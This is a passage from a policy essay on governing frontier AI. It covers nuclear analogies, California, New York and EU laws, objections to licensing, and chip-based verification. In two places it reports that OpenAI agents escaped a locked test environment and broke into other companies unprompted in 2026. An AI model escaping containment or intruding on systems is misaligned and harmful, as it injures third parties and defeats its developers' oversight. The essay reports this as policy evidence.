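Governments have dealt with this problem before. The International Atomic Energy Agency audits private installations, and chemical weapons inspectors visit private factories. Even the United States kept its nuclear monopoly only briefly. According to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), from a school of international studies in Singapore, it opened the field to commercial use in the 1950s because it feared falling behind. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model, since it makes each state responsible for what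 its companies do in space.

Some companies have also resisted less than expected. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the statement. This is good evidence that some developers would welcome a limit that also bound their rivals. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement asks only for the ability to slow down. Companies may be less willing to accept a limit that costs them money.

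### Copies

Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost. Klyman and Piliero note that many models only one generation behind the frontier are free to download. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing such a capability to the public.

Nobody has a complete answer to the copying of AI models. Nuclear secrets leaked too, but a spy who copied a bomb design still needed plutonium, whereas someone who copies an AI model has the finished product and needs only enough hardware to run it. Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling chips instead, though one of them says that published weights could undermine such controls. A collective body could also require permission before training or release, which would help with future models but could not recall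 those that developers have already published.

The question remained unsettled in 2026. In late July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The companies disagree about whether free copying is mainly a danger or a benefit, so it is unsurprising that they have not agreed on how to stop it.

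### Speed and the value of a lead

Nuclear technology went from the discovery of fission to a bomb in less than seven years, but the institutions to regulate it took much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. Backovsky and Bryson accept that institutions for AI are needed sooner, and they see this as a reason to start now. They argue that the agency was ready to carry out the treaty's inspections in 1970 because it had spent years building expertise and legitimacy. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise recommends doing the technical work on verification before the political opportunity arrives.

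Even with an early start, an AI agency would have to keep lowering its compute limits as training methods improve, and each revision could reopen the argument among its members. By contrast, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, so nuclear inspectors can use the same figure for decades.

AI Frontiers argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the value of AI increases gradually with its performance. A treaty on AI therefore has no obvious threshold to enforce. But the gradual increase also helps inspectors, because a small violation would bring only a small gain, unlike the atomic plant seizure that Baruch feared.

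The article allows that superintelligence might be different and give its first owner a lasting lead. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that the United States and China might agree to warn each other about large training runs if neither expected a lead to last, but a leader who expected a permanent advantage would have little reason to join. Negotiators would then face the situation of 1946, when only one side had the bomb, rather than that of 1968, when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons.

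### No Hiroshima

Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. Nobody could have said this about nuclear weapons after August 1945. Klyman and Piliero note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths, and hope governments will act without waiting for a comparable disaster.

The Baruch Plan failed despite agreement about the danger. But agreement doesn't always require a disaster. Molecular biologists paused their experiments in 1974, and later opposed creating mirror life, before anyone had been hurt. They could describe in some detail how the harm would happen, which is harder for AI researchers. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security institute at Stanford University, compares AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war. That comparison fits the evidence better, because scientists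 predicted nuclear winter from climate models and have never observed one.

The incidents of 2026 have weakened this objection without removing it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The break-ins are direct evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its systems, but much weaker evidence that a future system could kill millions of people. Agreement has also grown faster among developers than among governments, and only governments can make a treaty.

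### Four technologies compared

The five questions for a historical analogy give different answers for each technology. Nanotechnology here means Drexler's molecular manufacturing.

| Question | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scarce input? | Yes: plutonium and enriched uranium | Rarely; research grants in the 1970s, perhaps made-to-order DNA now | None known | Advanced chips for training, but much less for running a copied model |
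| Can outsiders detect the work? | Usually at declared sites; they missed Iraq's secret programme | Poorly; a defector revealed the scale of Biopreparat | Drexler expected not; nobody has had to try | Large training runs, yes; better methods and copied weights, hardly |
| How many developers? | Nine states with weapons | Very many laboratories, public and private | None with a working assembler | Perhaps ten companies at the frontier, mostly in two countries, and many behind it |
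| Do the parties agree on the danger? | On the bomb, yes; on who should disarm, no | Broadly on mirror life; less on gain-of-function research | No; chemists disputed whether assemblers were possible | Increasingly among developers, much less among governments |
| What does restraint cost? | Little for states that feel safe, since they may keep nuclear power | Little for mirror life, more for gain-of-function research | Little so far, because few people funded the work | A great deal, in money, useful products and military advantage |

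AI most resembles nuclear technology while a developer is training a frontier model, because training requires scarce equipment in a large building. Once someone has copied the model, it is more like a microbe, because people can easily hide it and make more copies. Vermeer treated the nuclear regime and the rules for genetic engineering as guides to two different futures for AI, but both could apply to the same model at different stages.

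The analogy between AI and nuclear technology is weakest on what countries would give up by restraining themselves. A collective body may be able to use chips to enforce a limit on AI, but the United States and China would still need a reason to accept one.

### Proof, template or warning

Some conclusions require a closer resemblance between AI and nuclear technology than others. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) use the analogy as proof that control is possible. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the chemical weapons inspectorate. They write that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

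The nuclear record refutes the claim that states can never restrain a dangerous technology. To show that they could restrain AI, supporters would need evidence that agreements caused much of the nuclear restraint, and that the same causes would work on AI. The first is uncertain because states also had other reasons to hold back. The second is even harder to show because governments value AI highly. Williams (2026) observes in *Disarmament by Replacement* that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but "almost never disarmed weapons they still valued".

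The nuclear order is also in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). That spring, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row.

A template for an institution needs a much closer match, but only in the features that make the institution work. Nuclear accounting depends on material that inspectors can weigh, so anyone copying it has to show that they can count something equally informative in a data centre. Trials at real sites would be the best evidence. Backovsky and Bryson want to copy the agency's structure instead. They admire its mix of political and technical expertise, and its independence, which allowed its director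 general to contradict the United States over Iraq in 2003. These qualities depend little on uranium, so they should transfer more easily.

An AI treaty that exempted the leading powers from full inspection, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, would be seriously flawed because its inspectors would stay out of the United States and China, where companies build almost all frontier models. A better template for those two countries is the series of treaties under which Washington and Moscow checked each other's weapons.

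Daley describes how difficult such bargaining can be. In early 1963, during talks on a nuclear test ban, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year still allowed underground tests, the ones that needed inspection. Daley calls the analogy with AI "methodological, not strategic", meaning that negotiators can learn from nuclear verification even if the reasons for nuclear restraint don't apply to AI.

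A warning requires the least resemblance between AI and nuclear technology, because only one cause of failure has to recur. According to a study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that froze the American lead in chips could be rejected for the same reason, and negotiators can check for this without knowing whether AI is as dangerous as a bomb. How much evidence a warning needs also depends on the action it supports. Protecting model weights from spies is worth the expense even if the risk is modest, but stopping all frontier training would need a much stronger case.

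People also draw different warnings from the same history. Many supporters of regulation remember the arms race that followed the Manhattan Project. Others see coming second in the race for advanced AI as the danger to avoid. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win that race, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, later called the race "Manhattan Project 2".

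## 2023 to 2026: Objections from researchers and developers

Many opponents of collective regulation make arguments that do not depend on the nuclear comparison. They include researchers who helped to invent modern AI, investors in start-ups, and companies whose leaders have warned of catastrophe. They say that the danger is speculative, that licensing would protect the largest companies, that controls would harm open research, that delay leads to avoidable deaths, and that rival countries would continue anyway. Opponents raised most of these arguments in 2024 against a California bill on frontier AI, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed.

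### California's Senate Bill 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of those models. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

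Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, prepare a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The state's attorney general could have sued violators for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). For a model that just met the cost threshold, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

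Under the bill, each developer would have judged its own model and sent the attorney general a statement of compliance, without needing a licence or any other advance approval. An earlier version included a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and a penalty for perjury. Wiener removed both in August on the industry's advice, as Bustamante recorded for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The amendments also limited most fines to violations that had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

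OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. The California Chamber of Commerce said after the veto that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber 2024). Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford University, feared that universities and open-weight developers might be held responsible for what strangers did with their models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported the bill. Wiener argued for it on the grounds that legislators usually wait for a technology to do harm and then wring their hands (quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Anthropic had asked for many of the amendments and afterwards judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its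 costs.

The Senate gave its final approval by 30 votes to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for something risky.

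The first reason supports a wider law, while the second supports a narrower one. The second is also weaker than it looks, because the same model that answers a customer's question can help plan an attack on a power grid. Newsom still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and on the day of the veto he announced that experts would help the state write better rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported.

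### The laws that followed

Newsom signed a narrower bill, Senate Bill 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no rule against releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, only after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

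The European Union's AI Act is stricter than either. Since August 2025, every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, and protect the weights. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

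| | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models or companies with the fullest duties | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
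| Effect on release | Banned if an unreasonable risk remains | None, but the developer must publish a report | None, but the developer must publish its safety plans | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | 10% of the training run's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

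A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million in the EU but only $1 million per violation in California. None of the laws in California, New York or the EU makes a developer wait for permission before training or release. The strongest objections to licensing are therefore predictions about a system that none of the three has tried, and experience with these laws can test them only in part.

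### Uses or models

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research because of existential risk was like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. He thought existing language models could not plan or understand the physical world, and that nobody yet had a design for a machine that could learn as well as a cat.

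Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, similarly argued that governments should regulate what people do with AI. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Rules for bombs and medical equipment make sense, he argued, but a motor's manufacturer can't guarantee that no customer will build a bomb. He thought SB 1047 made the mistake of holding the manufacturer responsible. His approach would also avoid the old difficulty of defining AI in law and leave decisions to regulators who already understand hospitals or banks.

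LeCun's point is a good one against rules for systems that nobody has built, as the history of the nanotechnology guidelines suggests, but it is much weaker against rules for existing models, which officials can test. Ng's comparison fails because a manufacturer cannot see how a motor is used after selling it, whereas an AI company that keeps a model's weights can see each request and refuse it. A law against attacks with biological weapons does little to deter someone who is willing to die in one, so the developer may be the last party before the attack who will obey a law. Some harms also have no user to prosecute, as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026 without anyone asking them to.

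Experts who make forecasts take the danger seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that they attribute about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if its capabilities advance rapidly. Their forecasts are evidence that many informed people disagree with LeCun, but they are still opinions about something that has never happened.

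A newer version of the objection does not depend on the danger being remote. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, call advanced AI transformative, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced, although AI has improved very fast on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The three think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. They criticise company leaders who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this belief and so focus on slowing the models' progress.

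Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and fit the technology around them. They want to reform those institutions and make resilience central to managing AI's risks. Resilience means being able to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, for example by repairing software flaws quickly or having hospitals ready for an epidemic. Two of the three had already set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that confining powerful AI to a few developers would leave society depending on a handful of points of failure.

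The great advantage of resilience over control is that it still works after someone has copied a model or ignored a treaty. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and if they are right, a government that relied on licensing alone would be poorly protected. But defences take time to build. Developers can repair a web browser within days, while vaccinating a population takes many months, so the case for slowing a dangerous capability is strongest where defenders are slow. Kapoor and colleagues also leave room for regulation, since the broad portfolio of defences they describe does not rule out testing models before release.

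### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

Regulatory capture worries both supporters and opponents of regulation. In 2023, LeCun accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fear to bring it about. Ng said that large companies were exaggerating the risk of extinction to avoid competing with free models. Neither man had to assume that anyone was lying, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still favour the rules that suit it best.

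The economic argument is that licensing favours established companies. Suppose that a licence costs $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $20 million. The established company also has staff who know the officials, and it can later offer those officials better-paid jobs.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, provides some quantitative evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites as the law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market had become 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining on its competitors. Part of the effect faded over the following months. Unlike the frontier laws, which exempt small businesses,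 the privacy law applied to businesses of every size.

Because of those exemptions, the objection does not apply to most start-ups, which cannot spend $100 million on a training run. The exemptions help less with the few challengers rich enough to threaten the leaders, because those companies face the full burden just as they start to compete. The use-based rules that Ng prefers can be harder on small businesses. A three-person company that makes software for hospitals would be subject to a law on medical AI, but the only rules in the table above that would apply to it are the EU's rules on particular uses.

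The lobbying over SB 1047 also does not fit the simplest version of the capture argument, in which safety rules protect the largest companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta used much of their influence to weaken the rules or stop them, though perhaps they would have preferred a federal licence to liability under state law. Capture can produce a weak regulator as easily as a strict one that keeps out competitors. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose what they considered excessive regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

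The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 outside experts and found that regulatory capture was among their main concerns, because AI companies might gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. This risk is a reason to design a collective body carefully, with its own researchers and funding and limits on staff moving between the agency and industry. Since each firm regulates itself under company safety frameworks, the risk of capture is a poor reason to prefer them.

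Sam Altman's record shows why people suspect the companies' motives. In May 2023 he called for an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards, in testimony to a Senate committee. A few days later OpenAI proposed an international agency. The company then opposed SB 1047, a bill that required no licence. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. By July 2026 OpenAI was helping its employees word an appeal for tools to slow AI development.

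Some of this has innocent explanations. Altman had always preferred federal or international rules to state ones, and he may have changed his mind about how fast China was catching up. But the agency he described in 2023 would have given or withheld approval, which he called disastrous two years later. He favoured licensing when nobody was close to enacting it, so his support is weak evidence that the industry would accept a licence. His later opposition is equally weak evidence that a licence would do harm.

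### Open models and outside scrutiny

On 31 October 2023, the day before Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. LeCun and Ng signed it, along with many critics of large technology companies. The signatories accepted that open models can be misused, but said that closed ones can be too, and that more public access and scrutiny make a technology safer. If only a few companies can examine the most powerful models, everyone else has to take their word about the dangers. Maria Ressa also signed the statement, and two years later she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, so support for openness is compatible with wanting a treaty.

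Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of business. Nvidia's chief executive promoted it in July 2026, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. It argues that open-weight models let a school or small business use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep its own data and avoid depending on one supplier. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see. The letter acknowledges that publishing weights carries real risks, but calls for testing models and basing protections on "real and demonstrated harms". It warns against "premature restrictions" that drive innovation abroad.

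The signatories had good commercial reasons to say so. Nvidia and the cloud companies sell the computing power that open models run on, and many of the others build products on models they did not pay to train. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) observed that the letter also defends lawful distillation.

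Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. He added that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop any terrorists. He wanted limits on distillation, tighter controls on chips, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

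His main disagreement with the letter was about who gains from wide access. He feared that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. The letter's evidence came mostly from software, where a defender who finds a flaw can send a repair to every user. Both sides may be right about their own examples, in which case neither openness nor secrecy is safer in general.

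Anthropic, too, stands to benefit from its position. The Next Web pointed out that the White House had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own open-weight release, which gave Anthropic a direct commercial grievance. The article also noted Anthropic's protest in June that restrictions on its own models hurt defenders more than adversaries, which is very close to what the letter says about open models. The article fairly added that none of this makes the argument about safety wrong.

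Both sides want models to be tested, so they are closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests. They have not settled whether a developer may publish a model that fails. If publication is still allowed, the test is a form of transparency, but if it is forbidden, the tester is in effect issuing licences, even if the law uses another name.

SB 1047 dealt awkwardly with open-weight models. Many critics said that its shutdown rule would end open-weight releases, because developers can't shut down copies held by other people. That objection no longer applied by the time of the vote, since the final text required a shutdown only of copies the developer controlled. But developers also had to consider how outsiders might alter a model, including by removing its safeguards, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from the altered version. This duty might well have ruled out publishing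 the weights of a truly dangerous model. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether anyone should publish such a model.

Scrutiny is easier to reconcile with control. Outsiders can learn much from a model's weights that they cannot learn through a chat window, and universities would lose some of this if frontier weights stayed closed. A regulator could make companies give accredited researchers deeper access at a secure site, as the audits in SB 1047 would have done on a small scale. But researchers would then need permission, and an agency might refuse those it found troublesome. Most proposals for an AI body hardly mention this loss.

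### What delay costs

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Despite the extreme language, his reasoning is ordinary. If AI will find cures, people who would have received them die during any delay, and slower economic growth leaves more people poor for longer.

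About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of some 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would result in roughly 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay would still save more of the people now alive than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If AI would prevent all deaths, the threshold is about 0.7 points. For a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, both thresholds are ten times as high.

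People who also count future generations will accept a much longer delay. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on a utilitarian view that counts everyone who might ever live, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. But a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk, which depends on whether researchers and governments would use the extra time well. Andreessen's slogan doesn't address this.

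The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts rated a deadly global catastrophe involving AI five times as likely in a world of rapid progress as in one of slow progress. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to policymakers and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a death toll of 10% of humanity was, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

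The benefits may also depend less on the speed of frontier research than Andreessen supposes. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If trials are the bottleneck, delaying a frontier model by several months might not delay a cure, and reforming trials could save more lives than racing to the next model. Malicious users don't have to wait for trials, so the same delay to the model could delay an attack by just as long.

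There are few measurements of what AI regulation costs. Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking, or roughly 5% to 9% in total. This forecast covered products such as software for screening job applicants, not frontier models. A group of economists measured what happened after the privacy law took effect and found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have had little value or made their money from data they should not have collected.

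Europeans have also had to wait for some AI products, or do without them. In 2024 Meta withheld image-capable models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, though its complaint was mainly about privacy law. In California, frontier companies kept releasing models throughout 2026 with SB 53 in force. That counts against the prediction that any safety law would drive them away, but SB 53 requires little beyond disclosure. A licence that took six months to obtain would be a far greater burden, and nobody can estimate how much greater from the effects of a disclosure law.

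### Countries that carry on

In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown by pointing to China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, as quoted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, have made the same argument against strict regulation at home. They say that if America's rivals will build the technology anyway, restraint gives up the benefits without removing the danger. The race models support part of this argument, because a careful developer with a careless competitor loses the benefits and still faces the danger.

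The narrow gap between the two countries makes the objection more pressing. The Decoder, summarising Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reported that American and Chinese models had been exchanging first place since early 2025 and that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. A long pause by the United States alone could well put China in front. But years of racing had apparently not given the United States a secure lead, so any win may be temporary.

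The objection that regulation helps foreign competitors is stronger against some rules than others. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident takes away very little of a developer's lead, and neither SB 1047 nor its successors required a halt in development. Some rules also bind foreign competitors. If DeepSeek offers its models in the EU, it has the same duties there as OpenAI. Chinese companies also face regulation at home. Since August 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many generative AI services to the public, though officials have used these rules largely to control political content. The objection is much stronger against a long halt in one country, but few of the people designing an international body want that.

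The objection to an international agreement is that China would refuse to join or would cheat. Whether cheating could be detected is a separate, technical question. One expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic". Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because an AI-assisted biological attack would threaten China too, and he accepts that testing works only if it is worldwide. But Anthropic wants to keep powerful chips out of China, which would make Chinese agreement harder to get.

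American voters and security specialists do not all share the president's priorities. In April 2026, Change Research told 2,702 registered voters that the United States might lose its lead over China if it adopted stricter rules. A majority still chose them, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported that survey. Neither survey is evidence of what China will do, but both weaken the claim that the trade-off is obvious.

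### What AI researchers think

LeCun and Hinton disagree, and both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so citing eminent names doesn't settle the question. Surveys are a better guide to what researchers think, but still not a very good one, because few people answer them and the questions rarely mention a regulator.

The largest recent survey is from University College London and is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the questionnaire, but the replies they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the researchers expect that people interested in such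 questions were more likely to answer.

Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. When asked for their single biggest worry, 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use, misinformation or jobs. This supports LeCun's view that catastrophe is not the profession's main concern. But another 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values and under control, and because respondents could give only one answer, the figures don't show how many would have ranked existential risk second or third.

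Two-thirds of the same researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about 40% disagreed that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible", while 29% agreed. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, which would be hard to combine with strict licensing. The survey included no question on whether they wanted a licensing agency or a treaty.

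Two other surveys asked more directly about regulation and ownership. In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 American AI experts, whom it found through conference programmes. Asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% chose not far enough, almost the same share as among the public. In a survey of 475 respondents published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, about 70% opposed halting research on AGI until there was a way to control it fully, but 82% thought that AGI developed by a private company should be publicly owned. That is surprisingly strong support for something like the Atomic Development Authority, though respondents could agree with the statement without considering who would run such a body.

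*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers about regulating AI that has experiences of its own. Immediate regulation of such systems was favoured by 41% and opposed by 40%. Two-thirds opposed an outright government ban, but 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them. These answers may not carry over to ordinary frontier models, whose dangers do not depend on whether they feel anything. The differences between the answers do show how much the results depend on the wording of the question.

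Opinion seems to have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That summer, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition first signed by 1,171 employees, had asked for the means to slow down. A petition can't show what share of the signatories' colleagues agreed. People who want slower progress also don't always want a new authority.

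Only a minority of AI researchers therefore oppose all regulation, and this was probably true before 2026 as well. In the 2025 survey a majority opposed a halt, though that may have changed. Most of what a collective body would do, including licensing and international inspection, falls between no regulation and a halt, and none of these surveys included a direct question about whether researchers would accept it.

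## 2023 to 2026: Could a body detect a violation?

Opponents of an international AI agreement expect some members to cheat. Whether inspectors would notice depends largely on what they have to look for, which in most verification proposals is large collections of advanced chips.

### Why proposals concentrate on chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating compute. Large training runs are hard to hide. Governments can deny someone advanced chips, which they can't do with an idea. Officials can also count operations, which gives them a rough measure of what a model may be able to do.

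Very few companies make the chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could therefore count new chips at a handful of factories.

Ownership is fairly easy to trace as well. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and matched 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million, under 6% of the total, to China. The other 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. But an inspector can't locate chips from the owner's name alone, and Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was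 looking only for large sites.

### Compute thresholds

Some compute thresholds limit the total number of operations in a training run. Others limit the speed of a cluster, a group of chips connected to work on one task, and inspectors can apply these before anyone has trained a model there. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare differ widely in how many operations they allow. The strictest, the MIRI draft, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the loosest would allow a thousand times as many.

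There are reasons both to raise the compute threshold and to lower it. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, including some that are no longer remarkable. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European Union's threshold tenfold. But a threshold meant to prevent a particular danger has to fall as training methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel could lower it when a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute.

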